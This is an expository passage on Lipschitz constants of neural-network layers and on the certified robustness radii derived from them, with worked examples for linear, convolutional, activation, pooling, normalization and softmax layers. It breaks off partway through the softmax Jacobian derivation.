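# Lipschitz constants of softmax and other neural-network layers, and the robustness guarantees built on them

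## How does a Lipschitz constant certify a classifier's prediction?

A Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how fast a function can change. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving any input by a distance d moves the output by at most L × d. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a mathematician at Bonn. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces an early form of this inequality to his 1864 study of Fourier series.

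A neural network that classifies images is a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a final step called softmax usually turns the scores into probabilities. The network's Lipschitz constant limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes, so one can use it to calculate how far the image has to move before another class can overtake the top one. This distance is called a certified radius, and any smaller change to the image leaves the prediction the same.

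Interest in such guarantees grew out of the discovery that very small changes to an input can make a network fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would switch its label. They found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero. Digits under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which a person could hardly read, were still classified correctly about half the time. A network can therefore do well on noisy inputs and still fail on inputs much closer to the original.

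Many researchers responded with defences, which others then broke. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) cites an examination of defences accepted at one 2018 conference, many of which failed soon after the acceptances came out. The best-known defence, adversarial training, trains the network on altered images. But the search for the worst alteration is only approximate, so, as Brau and colleagues explain, good results against known attacks prove nothing about untried ones. Ideally, one would prove that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of the input. Exact proofs are possible for small networks, but the problem is NP-complete for the common ReLU networks (those whose layers replace negative values with zero), so no known method stays fast in every case as the network grows. A certificate from a Lipschitz constant is not exact, but once the constant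 is known, it can be computed from the scores that the network already produces.

### Distances, Jacobians and the constant

Whether a change to an input counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The l1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the l2 norm is its ordinary straight-line length, and the l-infinity norm is its largest absolute entry. For the vector (3, −4), these are 7, 5 and 4 respectively. All three are cases of the lp norm, which is computed by raising the absolute entries to the power p, adding them up and taking the p-th root, with l-infinity as the limit as p grows. In an image, a change with a small l-infinity norm may alter every pixel, but only slightly. A change with a small l1 norm can alter a few pixels noticeably or many pixels by a tiny amount.

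With a norm chosen, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Any number larger than L also satisfies the inequality, so an overestimate still gives a valid certificate, but with a smaller radius. A radius computed from an underestimate does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

The simplest case is a linear function, which multiplies its input by a matrix W. Its Lipschitz constant is the induced norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The induced norm is the largest column sum of absolute entries for l1, the largest row sum of absolute entries for l-infinity, and the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, for l2. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has an induced norm of 7 in l1, 9 in l-infinity and √45, or about 6.71, in l2. Because the constant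 depends on the norm, it has a definite meaning only when the norm is stated.

Very close to a point x, a curved function behaves like multiplication by its Jacobian at x, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The induced norm of that matrix is therefore the local Lipschitz constant at x. A local constant can also be defined over a region, such as a ball around an image. The global constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's induced norm over all inputs. It cannot be larger, because the change in output between x and y is the sum of the small changes along the straight line joining them, and the function stretches each step by at most the supremum. It cannot be smaller, because at a point where the Jacobian's norm is close to the supremum, the function stretches a tiny step in the most stretched direction by nearly that much.

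Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state this equality on the condition that the set of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two inputs stays in the set. The set of images with pixel values from 0 to 1 meets this condition. A ReLU network's Jacobian does not exist at the network's kinks, but the supremum can be taken over the points where it does exist. A local constant can be far smaller than the global one. For example, the function x² has a constant of 2 between −1 and 1, but it has no finite constant on the whole real line because its slope grows without bound.

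A deep network chains many layers, and the supremum of its Jacobian norm can't be read off directly, so the usual approach is to bound its Lipschitz constant with the composition rule. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then applying g after f gives a function whose constant is at most L_g · L_f. This follows from applying the definition twice, since the distance between g(f(x)) and g(f(y)) is at most L_g times the distance between f(x) and f(y), which is at most L_f · ‖x − y‖. Tsuzuku and colleagues list two related l2 rules for branching networks. Adding the outputs of two functions gives a constant of at most the sum of their constants, and concatenating the outputs gives at most the square root of the sum of the squared constants.

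Szegedy and colleagues had already used the composition rule in their 2013 paper to study AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers of learned weights. Their bounds for those layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and the product of the eight is about 793,000. Such a product is usually far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, because successive layers seldom stretch the same direction the most. They noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training.

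### From the margin to a radius

How small a perturbation must be to guarantee an unchanged prediction depends on the margin, which is the highest class score minus the second highest. Let F(x) be the vector of scores at input x, and let c be the class with the highest score. Suppose that F is L-Lipschitz with respect to the lp norm on both inputs and scores, and add a perturbation δ to the input.

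Let d = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the resulting change in the scores. By the definition of the constant, ‖d‖_p ≤ L · ‖δ‖_p. Now take any rival class j. Before the perturbation, c led j by F_c(x) − F_j(x). Afterwards the lead is

F_c(x) − F_j(x) − (d_j − d_c),

so j can catch up only if d_j − d_c is at least as large as the old lead. The remaining step is to limit d_j − d_c. This difference is the inner product of d with a vector that has +1 in position j, −1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. Hölder's inequality, a standard result, bounds an inner product by the lp norm of one vector times the lq norm of the other, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The vector with one +1 and one −1 has lq norm 2^(1/q). Hence

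d_j − d_c ≤ 2^(1/q) · ‖d‖_p ≤ 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖_p.

The closest rival starts exactly one margin behind. No class can catch up, and the prediction stays the same, as long as

‖δ‖_p < margin / (2^(1/q) · L).

The inequality is strict because two classes may tie at exactly that distance.

| Norm for inputs and scores | q | Factor 2^(1/q) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | infinity | 1 | margin / L |
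| l2 | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.414 | margin / (√2 · L) |
| l-infinity | 1 | 2 | margin / (2 · L) |

The factor is the most that the lead can shrink when the vector of scores moves by a distance of 1. In l-infinity every score can move by 1 at once, so the leader can drop by 1 while the rival rises by 1, and the lead shrinks by 2. In l1 the changes to the two scores can total at most 1, so the lead shrinks by at most 1. In l2 the lead shrinks most when the leader drops and the rival rises by 1/√2 each, which reduces the lead by √2.

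Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the l2 version in 2018 for the logits, without softmax. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) has the version for general p, and Luo and colleagues derive it from Hölder's inequality as above. Nobody can improve the factor without further information about the network, because a larger radius computed from L and the margin alone would be wrong for some function. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives an example in which the top class's score falls by half the margin and the rival class's score rises by half, at exactly the certified distance.

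Consider a classifier with three classes and scores (3.0, 1.2, 0.4). The margin is 1.8. If the network has an l2 constant of 1, the certified radius is 1.8 / 1.414, or 1.27. If the constant is 20, the radius is only 0.064. A common test radius for small colour images is 36/255, or 0.141, so the prediction passes the test with the first network and fails it with the second. With this margin, the prediction would pass for any constant below about 9.0. The test radius is small. It is the l2 length of a change of 36 grey levels (out of 255) to a single colour value of one pixel. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image, it comes to about two thirds of a grey level each.

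A large margin is therefore not enough to show that a prediction is robust. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten, so the certified radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on one image, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. With the product of 793,000 for AlexNet as the constant, a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 0.000009, which is correct but too small to be useful.

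### A separate constant for each rival class

The derivation above allows for the worst case, in which the leading score falls while a rival score rises, both as fast as L permits. In a real network, the scores of two classes may largely move together, and then their difference changes slowly. We can use this by bounding the difference directly. For each rival j, the function F_c − F_j has a single output, and its Lipschitz constant L_cj is the supremum of the lq norm of its gradient. Class j cannot overtake c within a distance of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / L_cj, so the certified radius is the smallest of these quotients over all rivals. The factor 2^(1/q) is no longer needed because L_cj already accounts for both scores. Since L_cj is never more than 2^(1/q) · L, this pairwise radius is never smaller than the one derived above.

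In the earlier example, the network has L = 1 and scores (3.0, 1.2, 0.4). If the difference between the first two scores has constant 0.9, then no perturbation smaller than 1.8/0.9 = 2.0 can raise the second score above the first. If the difference between the first and third has constant 1.4, that gap is larger, at 2.6, but it can shrink faster, so the bound for the third class is 2.6/1.4 ≈ 1.86. The certified radius is the smaller of the two bounds, so it rises from 1.27 to 1.86 and is now set by the third class instead of the runner-up.

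Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a local form of this finer certificate in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, a year before the paper by Tsuzuku and colleagues. They choose a ball of radius R around the input and bound the gradient of each score difference only inside that ball. The resulting quotient is valid only up to R, since the scores might change faster outside the ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of the quotient and R. They then pick the R that gives the largest certified radius. Suppose that a single rival trails by 1.8. If the constant within R = 0.5 is 2, the quotient is 0.9 but the certified radius is only 0.5. If the constant within R = 0.8 is 2.25, the quotient and R are both 0.8, so the certified radius is 0.8. If the constant within R = 1.5 is 3.6, the quotient is 0.5, and so is the certified radius. For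 a linear classifier, the constants are the same everywhere, and the certified radius equals the distance to the nearest change of prediction.

Hein and Andriushchenko avoided global constants because an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions and change abruptly between them. Its global constant would reflect only the abrupt transitions, even for an input far from all of them. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than those obtained from global constants of the individual scores. Their method also treated the classes in pairs, which may account for part of that gain. It required a lot of computation. They worked it out for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation needed rises rapidly with more layers.

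Tsuzuku and colleagues instead accepted a global constant because it is faster to compute, but they kept a pairwise refinement that takes little computation. If the last layer is linear, with weight vectors w_c and w_j for classes c and j, then L_cj is at most ‖w_c − w_j‖ times the constant of all the earlier layers. The earlier layers' constant is the same for every pair, so only ‖w_c − w_j‖ has to be computed separately for each one.

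They also estimated that, on a small network with ordinary training, a local constant would have given radii only 1.13 times as large as the global constant did. Most of the slack came from the computed upper bound. These estimates are rough because they use the largest gradients found by a search, which may fall below the true maximum. For the same reason, the largest gradient sampled near an image cannot be used as the local constant. If it is too small, dividing the margin by it gives a radius that may be too large.

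Tsuzuku and colleagues made the method practical by changing how the network was trained. They added √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius they wanted to certify, so the correct class had to outscore every other class by that much for the network to count as right. This raised the small network's median certified l2 radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The smallest adversarial changes that an attack found were a median of 1.72 times as large as the certified radius, which leaves limited room for improvement on that network. An l2 certificate guarantees a smaller radius in l-infinity, because a change of at most r to each of n pixels can have an l2 length of r · √n. The l2 radius of 1.02 becomes an l-infinity radius of 0.036. A convex-relaxation method by Kolter and Wong, which takes far more computation, certified an l-infinity radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples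 with the same architecture.

### Stability, correctness and certified robust accuracy

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, because the derivation does not use the true label. If a network confidently classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the certificate shows only that every image within the certified radius gets the same wrong label. A large radius does not always indicate a good classifier either, since a classifier that returns the same class for every input is stable at every distance.

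For this reason researchers report certified robust accuracy (CRA), which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε in a chosen norm. The constant classifier has a CRA no higher than its ordinary accuracy, which is poor. For a network with an l2 constant of 1 and a test radius of 36/255, an image counts under the plain certificate if the true class leads every other class by more than about 0.20. CRA equals ordinary accuracy at a radius of zero and never rises as ε grows.

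CRA is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which no change of size ε alters the prediction. Some inputs are robust although the certificate is too weak to prove it. Attacks give an upper bound, since each adversarial example they find proves that an input is not robust. If a network has a CRA of 60% and an attack leaves it with 75% accuracy at the same radius on the same test set, its true robust accuracy on that set is between 60% and 75%. A better certificate or a better attack could narrow the range.

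## What are the Lipschitz constants of the common layers?

The composition rule bounds a network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' constants, all taken in the same norm. For most layers, a short calculation gives the exact constant. Convolutions take more work. Layer normalization has a constant in the hundreds, which inflates the bound for any network that contains it.

### Linear layers

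A linear, or fully connected, layer computes Wx + b from its input x. The bias b cancels in the difference between two outputs, so its Lipschitz constant is the induced norm of the weight matrix W.

For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant in l1 is the largest column sum of absolute entries. Changing input entry j alone by 1 changes the output by column j, and any other input change of l1 length 1 is a weighted average of such single-entry changes, up or down, so it can't change the output by more than the largest column sum. In l-infinity, the constant is the largest row sum of absolute entries, because every input entry can move by 1 at once, and if the directions match the signs in row i, output i moves by that row's sum. In l2, the constant is the largest singular value of W. The squared length of Wv is vᵀWᵀWv, and its largest value over all vectors v of length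 1 is the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, which is the square of that singular value.

The matrix W with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) has column sums of 1 and 5, so its l1 constant is 5. Both rows sum to 3, so its l-infinity constant is 3. For l2, WᵀW has rows (1, 2) and (2, 13), and its eigenvalues solve λ² − 14λ + 9 = 0. The larger eigenvalue is 7 + √40 ≈ 13.32, and its square root gives an l2 constant of about 3.65.

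All three values are tight. For each one, the layer scales the size of some input change by exactly that factor, and because the layer is linear, this holds at every input. The l2 constant is never more than the square root of the product of the other two, here √15 ≈ 3.87. This gives a quick upper bound when the singular values would take too long to compute.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

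Finding all the singular values of a large matrix takes time that grows with the cube of its size, and training changes the weights at every step. Most software therefore approximates the spectral norm with an iterative method. The usual choice is power iteration, which Luo and colleagues trace to a 1929 paper by von Mises and Pollaczek-Geiringer:

1. Draw a random vector v of length 1.
2. Multiply v by W, then by Wᵀ, and rescale the result to length 1.
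3. Repeat step 2 as often as the time allows.
4. Return the length of Wv.

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The direction with the largest singular value soon dominates, so the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm. For the matrix above and the starting vector (1, 0), the successive estimates are 1, 3.493 and 3.6498, and the true value is 3.6503.

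The estimates approach the spectral norm from below, because each one is the stretch of a single vector and the spectral norm is the largest stretch over all vectors. If the iteration stops early, the estimate is too small to be safe in a certificate. The method is slow when the two largest singular values are close together. If their ratio is 0.99, it takes about 340 rounds to shrink the unwanted part of v a thousandfold relative to the wanted part. To save time, some training methods run only one round per update.

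Tsuzuku and colleagues dealt with this by adding a correction that makes the estimate an upper bound unless the random starting vector is unlucky. If the largest bound from 128 independent starting vectors is used, they estimate that the probability of failure is below 10⁻¹².

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above and needs no random start. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, based it on the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. The Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of all squared singular values, so it is never below the largest one. The algorithm tightens this bound by repeated squaring:

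1. Set G = W.
2. Replace G by GᵀG, which squares every singular value.
3. After t repetitions of step 2, take the Frobenius norm of G and then its 2ᵗ-th root.

Squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, and the root undoes the squaring. For the example matrix, the Frobenius norm is √14 ≈ 3.7417. One repetition gives 3.6526, and a second gives a value about 0.000003 above the true 3.6503. The bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal. With 512 equal singular values, the first bound is 22.6 times the true value, but the bound is 5% too large after six repetitions and 0.3% too large after ten.

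The numbers in G grow or shrink very fast, so a program has to rescale G at every step and record the factors. It must undo the rescaling at the end, or the result is no longer an upper bound. In a numerical comparison by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. But each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices, whereas power iteration only needs matrix-vector products and never has to store the matrix itself.

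### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over an image and outputs the weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. The image usually has several channels, such as the three colours of a photograph, and the layer has a separate kernel for each pair of input and output channels. This operation is linear, so it is equivalent to multiplying by one large matrix, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is the induced norm of that matrix.

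A convolutional layer's matrix is usually too large to write down. For 32-by-32 images with 64 channels in and out, it has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, which makes more than four billion entries. With 3-by-3 kernels, the layer has only 36,864 weights, which the matrix repeats in shifted positions, and all other entries are zero.

The l1 and l-infinity constants can be computed directly from the kernels. The matrix row for an output pixel contains every weight into its channel, so the l-infinity constant is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one output channel. The l1 constant is the largest sum of absolute weights out of any one input channel. Both are exact if the image is at least as large as the kernel.

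The l2 constant depends on how the layer handles the edge of the image, where part of the kernel hangs over. With circular padding, the image wraps around to the opposite edge. A wave that passes through such a convolution keeps its frequency, but may become stronger or weaker and may shift. The Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, therefore splits the large matrix into small independent parts. With a single channel, each frequency has one multiplier, given by the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the kernel. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018) proves that the singular values are exactly the magnitudes of these multipliers.

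For an n-by-n image and a layer with c channels in and out, the multiplier at each of the n² frequencies is a c-by-c matrix. The layer's l2 constant is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. In the example above, there are 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of one with 65,536 rows. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) estimates that computing all the singular values with the fast Fourier transform takes on the order of n²c²(c + log n) operations. For this layer, that is roughly a million times fewer than decomposing the large matrix directly. The paper also introduces a method that uses the kernel's repetition across the image. Delattre and colleagues instead run Gram iteration on all the small matrices in parallel and take the largest result, which is an upper bound on the layer's constant at every step.

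For example, the one-dimensional kernel (−1, 2, −1) multiplies a wave of frequency ω by 2 − 2cos ω. A constant signal (ω = 0) becomes zero, while a signal that alternates between +1 and −1 (ω = π) becomes four times as large. If the signal has even length, the alternating pattern fits around the circle, so the l2 constant is exactly 4.

By the frequency rule, a convolution preserves all distances only if its multiplier has magnitude 1 at every frequency. Preserving distances is useful in networks built to have a small constant, but the condition is restrictive. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a single-channel kernel with circular padding meets it only if the kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a layer only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign.

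Most image classifiers use zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros. The rows of the large matrix then no longer wrap around, so the Fourier calculation is not exact. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) uses the circular matrix to approximate the zero-padded one for large images. The approximation can be too high or too low. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1) and a signal of length 4, the constant is 4 with circular padding and 3.62 with zero padding. At length 3 it is 3 with circular padding and 3.41 with zero padding, because the alternating pattern does not fit around a circle of odd length. A certificate that used the circular value here would underestimate the constant. The difference shrinks as the signal grows, and at length 32 the two constants are 4 and 3.99.

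Adding k − 1 rows and columns of zeros to the image, where k is the kernel width, removes the risk. A circular convolution on the enlarged image gives the same outputs as the zero-padded convolution on the original, once the extra outputs are dropped. Adding zeros leaves distances unchanged and dropping outputs cannot increase them, so the circular constant for the enlarged image is an upper bound on the zero-padded constant for the original. For the signal of length 3, the circular constant at length 5 is 3.62, which is above the zero-padded constant of 3.41.

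Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, avoid the Fourier transform for zero padding. They convolve the kernel with itself instead of squaring the large matrix, using enough padding to keep the whole result, then sum the absolute weights and take the root. For example, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) becomes (1, −4, 6, −4, 1), whose absolute weights add up to 16. The square root, 4, is an upper bound for signals of every length.

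Power iteration works with either kind of padding if it alternates the convolution with its transpose, but it again approaches the constant from below. A popular shortcut is to reshape the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and take its spectral norm, which can be well below the true constant. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1), the reshaped matrix is a single row with norm √6 ≈ 2.45, while the convolution's constant is 4.

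### Activation functions

Most activation functions apply the same one-variable function to each entry of a vector, so their Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute slope of that function. The constant is the same in every lp norm, because no entry's change can grow by more than this factor.

ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The hyperbolic tangent also has a constant of 1, because its slope reaches a maximum of 1 at input 0. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, has slopes that approach 1 without reaching it, and its constant is still 1. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has the slope s(1 − s), where s is its output. This slope is largest at input 0, where s is 1/2, so the constant is 1/4. Luo and colleagues note that an earlier paper had listed 1 for the sigmoid. That value is a valid upper bound, but each sigmoid layer then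 adds an unnecessary factor of 4 to the product of the network's layer constants.

GELU, an activation that many transformers use, has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.129, higher than the commonly assumed 1. GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the standard normal density. The derivative of this slope is φ(x)(2 − x²), which is positive between −√2 and √2 and negative outside, so the slope peaks at x = √2, where it equals 0.921 + 0.208, or about 1.129. The slope at −√2 is about −0.129, which is smaller in absolute value, so the peak determines the constant. The related Swish function, x times its sigmoid, has a constant of about 1.10, reached near x = 2.40. Over twelve GELU layers, the product of the constants is about 4.3, so a certificate that assumed 1 for each layer could overstate the radius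 by that factor.

GroupSort is a sorting activation that divides the entries of a vector into groups and sorts each group. MaxMin is the version with groups of two, which turns (2, 5) into (5, 2). When no two entries in a group are equal, a small enough change to the input leaves their order the same, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix. Permutation matrices have an induced norm of 1 in every lp norm, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. ReLU has the same constant, but it can remove a change entirely, since it maps −3 and −1 to the same output. A sorting activation never shrinks a sufficiently small change, which helps in networks whose layers must all have a constant of at most 1.

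Softmax too makes each output depend on all the inputs, and its l2 constant is 1/2, as the next section shows.

### Pooling and residual connections

Pooling layers shrink an image by summarising small windows of pixels. Average pooling is linear, so the matrix formulas apply. If the windows do not overlap and each contains m pixels, every row of the matrix has m entries of 1/m and every column has at most one. The constant is 1 in l-infinity, 1/m in l1 and 1/√m in l2. For 2-by-2 windows these are 1, 1/4 and 1/2. Overlap raises the l1 and l2 values. With 3-by-3 windows placed two pixels apart, one pixel can belong to four windows, so the l1 constant is 4/9 and the l2 constant is at most √(4/9 · 1) = 2/3.

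Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window. If no pixel changes by more than d, no maximum can change by more than d, so the l-infinity constant is 1 whether or not the windows overlap. For l2, the squared change of each maximum is at most the sum of the squared changes in its window. If each pixel appears in at most r windows, summing over all windows counts its squared change at most r times. The l2 constant is therefore at most √r, and the same argument with absolute changes gives an upper bound of r for l1.

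These bounds are tight. A pixel that is brighter than all its neighbours is the maximum of every window that contains it, so raising it by d raises r outputs by d. The l2 constant of max pooling is therefore 1 for non-overlapping windows and 2 for 3-by-3 windows placed two pixels apart. If the windows move one pixel at a time, r is 9 and the constant is 3. Using a constant of 1 for overlapping windows underestimates the product of the layer constants.

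LipNeXt uses l2 pooling, which replaces each group of values with its Euclidean length. By the triangle inequality, the lengths of two vectors differ by at most the length of their difference, so l2 pooling over non-overlapping groups has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a block computes x + φ(x). If φ has constant L, the rule for added outputs gives the block a constant of at most 1 + L in any norm. The bound is tight for φ(x) = Lx, where both terms point in the same direction, but it can be very loose. For φ(x) = −x/2, the bound is 1.5 and the true constant is 0.5. The excess grows with depth. Fifty blocks with L = 0.1 have a product bound of about 117, and fifty with L = 1 have one of about 10¹⁵.

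Luo and colleagues extend this rule to any feedforward network with branches that add up. They multiply the constants along each path from input to output, then add the products for all paths. Two residual blocks, each with L = 0.5, have four paths with products of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 2.25, or 1.5².

### Normalization layers

Layer normalization, a standard part of transformers, rescales each token's vector to a common size. It subtracts the mean of the vector's n entries and divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a small number, often 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γᵢ and adds a learned shift.

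Leave out the learned scale and shift at first, and let y be the vector after subtraction of the mean. The derivative of the division step is

(1/√(σ² + ε)) · (I − yyᵀ/(‖y‖² + nε)),

where I is the identity matrix. As *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) explains, the matrix in the second bracket leaves every direction at right angles to y unchanged and shrinks the direction of y itself. Its spectral norm is therefore 1. Subtracting the mean is a projection, which also has a spectral norm of 1. For vectors with at least three entries, the local l2 constant of layer normalization is thus exactly 1/√(σ² + ε).

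This is largest when all entries of the vector are equal, so that the variance is zero. The global constant is 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 0.00001, and no smaller constant works. For example, the zero vector stays at zero, while (0.001, −0.001, 0.001, −0.001) becomes about (0.302, −0.302, 0.302, −0.302), so the distance between them grows by a factor of about 302. With the learned scale, the constant is at most 316 times the largest |γᵢ|, and equals that bound if all the |γᵢ| are equal.

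The large value comes only from vectors whose entries are almost equal. At a variance of 1 the local constant is about 1, and at a variance of 0.01 it is about 10. But a global bound has to cover every vector, including ones the network may never produce. A transformer has many such layers, and two in a row contribute a factor of 100,000 to the product.

Without ε, the local constant is 1/σ, which grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) states that this version is not Lipschitz continuous, although its outputs stay bounded, with no entry larger than √n. For example, the vectors (d, −d) and (−d, d) become (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for every positive d, so the inputs can be arbitrarily close while the outputs stay the same distance apart.

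RMSNorm, a simpler variant, divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. The same derivation gives a constant of 1/√ε before the learned scale is applied, reached at the zero vector. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) first assumes that the inputs to normalization stay a fixed distance away from zero, then drops the assumption because ε alone makes the constant finite. The assumption would give a much smaller constant if one could prove it. For example, if the root mean square is always at least 0.5, the constant is at most 2, compared with 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵.

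Published bounds for layer normalization in l-infinity are much larger. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that layer normalization with ε has a finite constant, but describes its bound as loose. Ye (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, derives a bound of n/√ε times the largest |γᵢ|, which is about 243,000 for a vector of 768 entries and scales of 1. Converting the l2 constant gives a better bound for the same vector and scales, √(n/ε) or about 8,800, because the l-infinity norm of a matrix with n columns is at most √n times its spectral norm.

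Batch normalization has a similar formula, but a trained classifier normalizes each channel with a mean and variance recorded during training, which don't depend on the input. The layer therefore multiplies channel i by γᵢ/√(σᵢ² + ε), where γᵢ is the learned scale and σᵢ² is the recorded variance, and adds a constant. Its Lipschitz constant in every lp norm is exactly the largest of these multipliers in absolute value. For example, a channel with a scale of 1 and a recorded variance of 0.25 has a multiplier of about 2. The constant can only come near 316 if a channel hardly varied in training or has a large learned scale.

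Because the layer is a fixed linear map apart from the added constant, one can merge it with the linear layer before it and compute a single Lipschitz constant for both, as Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest. This constant can be much smaller than the product of the separate ones. Suppose the linear layer multiplies two entries by 4 and 0.5, and batch normalization then multiplies them by 0.25 and 2. The separate constants are 4 and 2, with a product of 8, but the merged layer multiplies both entries by 1, so its constant is 1.

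During training, batch normalization instead uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, so each output depends on every image in the batch. *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks* (2020) gives a bound of 2/√ε for this version, which is about 632 for the same ε. This bound isn't needed to certify a trained network that uses its recorded statistics when it classifies.

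The table lists the constants. For normalization layers, n is the number of entries in the vector, and the layer normalization row leaves out the learned scale. "Exact" means that no smaller constant is valid.

| Layer | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Largest column sum | Largest singular value | Largest row sum | Exact |
| Convolution, circular padding | Largest sum of absolute weights out of an input channel | Largest spectral norm over all frequencies | Largest sum of absolute weights into an output channel | Exact |
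| Convolution, zero padding | As above | At most the circular value for an image enlarged by k − 1 | As above | Exact in l1 and l-infinity, upper bound in l2 |
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 | 1 | 1 | Exact |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Exact |
| GELU | 1.129 | 1.129 | 1.129 | Exact to three decimals |
| GroupSort, MaxMin | 1 | 1 | 1 | Exact |
| Average pooling, separate windows of m pixels | 1/m | 1/√m | 1 | Exact |
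| Max pooling, each pixel in up to r windows | r | √r | 1 | Exact |
| Residual block x + φ(x), where φ has constant L | At most 1 + L | At most 1 + L | At most 1 + L | Reached for some φ, often loose |
| Layer normalization with ε | At most √(n/ε) | 1/√ε | At most √(n/ε) | Exact in l2 |
| Layer normalization without ε | None | None | None | No finite constant |
| Batch normalization, recorded statistics | Largest \|γᵢ\|/√(σᵢ² + ε) | Same | Same | Exact |

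## What is the Lipschitz constant of softmax?

Softmax turns a vector of n scores into n positive numbers that add up to 1. For a score vector x, output i is

s_i = exp(λx_i) / (exp(λx_1) + ... + exp(λx_n)),

where the positive number λ is the inverse temperature. Standard softmax has λ = 1. As λ approaches zero, every output approaches 1/n. As λ grows, nearly all the probability moves to the highest score, unless another score ties with it. For scores (2, 1, 0), the top output is 0.42 with λ = 0.25, 0.67 with λ = 1 and 0.98 with λ = 4.

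The Lipschitz constant of softmax is λ/2 for every p when the same lp norm measures both the scores and the outputs, so standard softmax (λ = 1) has a constant of 1/2. Many papers have used 1 instead, and at least one has used 1/4. Each is correct for some pair of norms, but neither is the constant in l2.

### The Jacobian

When score x_i rises, the numerator of s_i grows at the rate λ·exp(λx_i), and so does the sum in the denominator. The quotient rule gives a derivative of λs_i − λs_i², or λs_i(1 − s_i). When a different score x_j rises, only the denominator grows, and s_i changes at the rate −λs_i s_j. In matrix form, the Jacobian is

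J = λ(Diag(s) − ssᵀ).

Diag(s) has the outputs on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ssᵀ has the product s_i s_j in row i and column j. For s = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and λ = 1, the rows of J are (0.21, −0.14, −0.07), (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02) and (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09).

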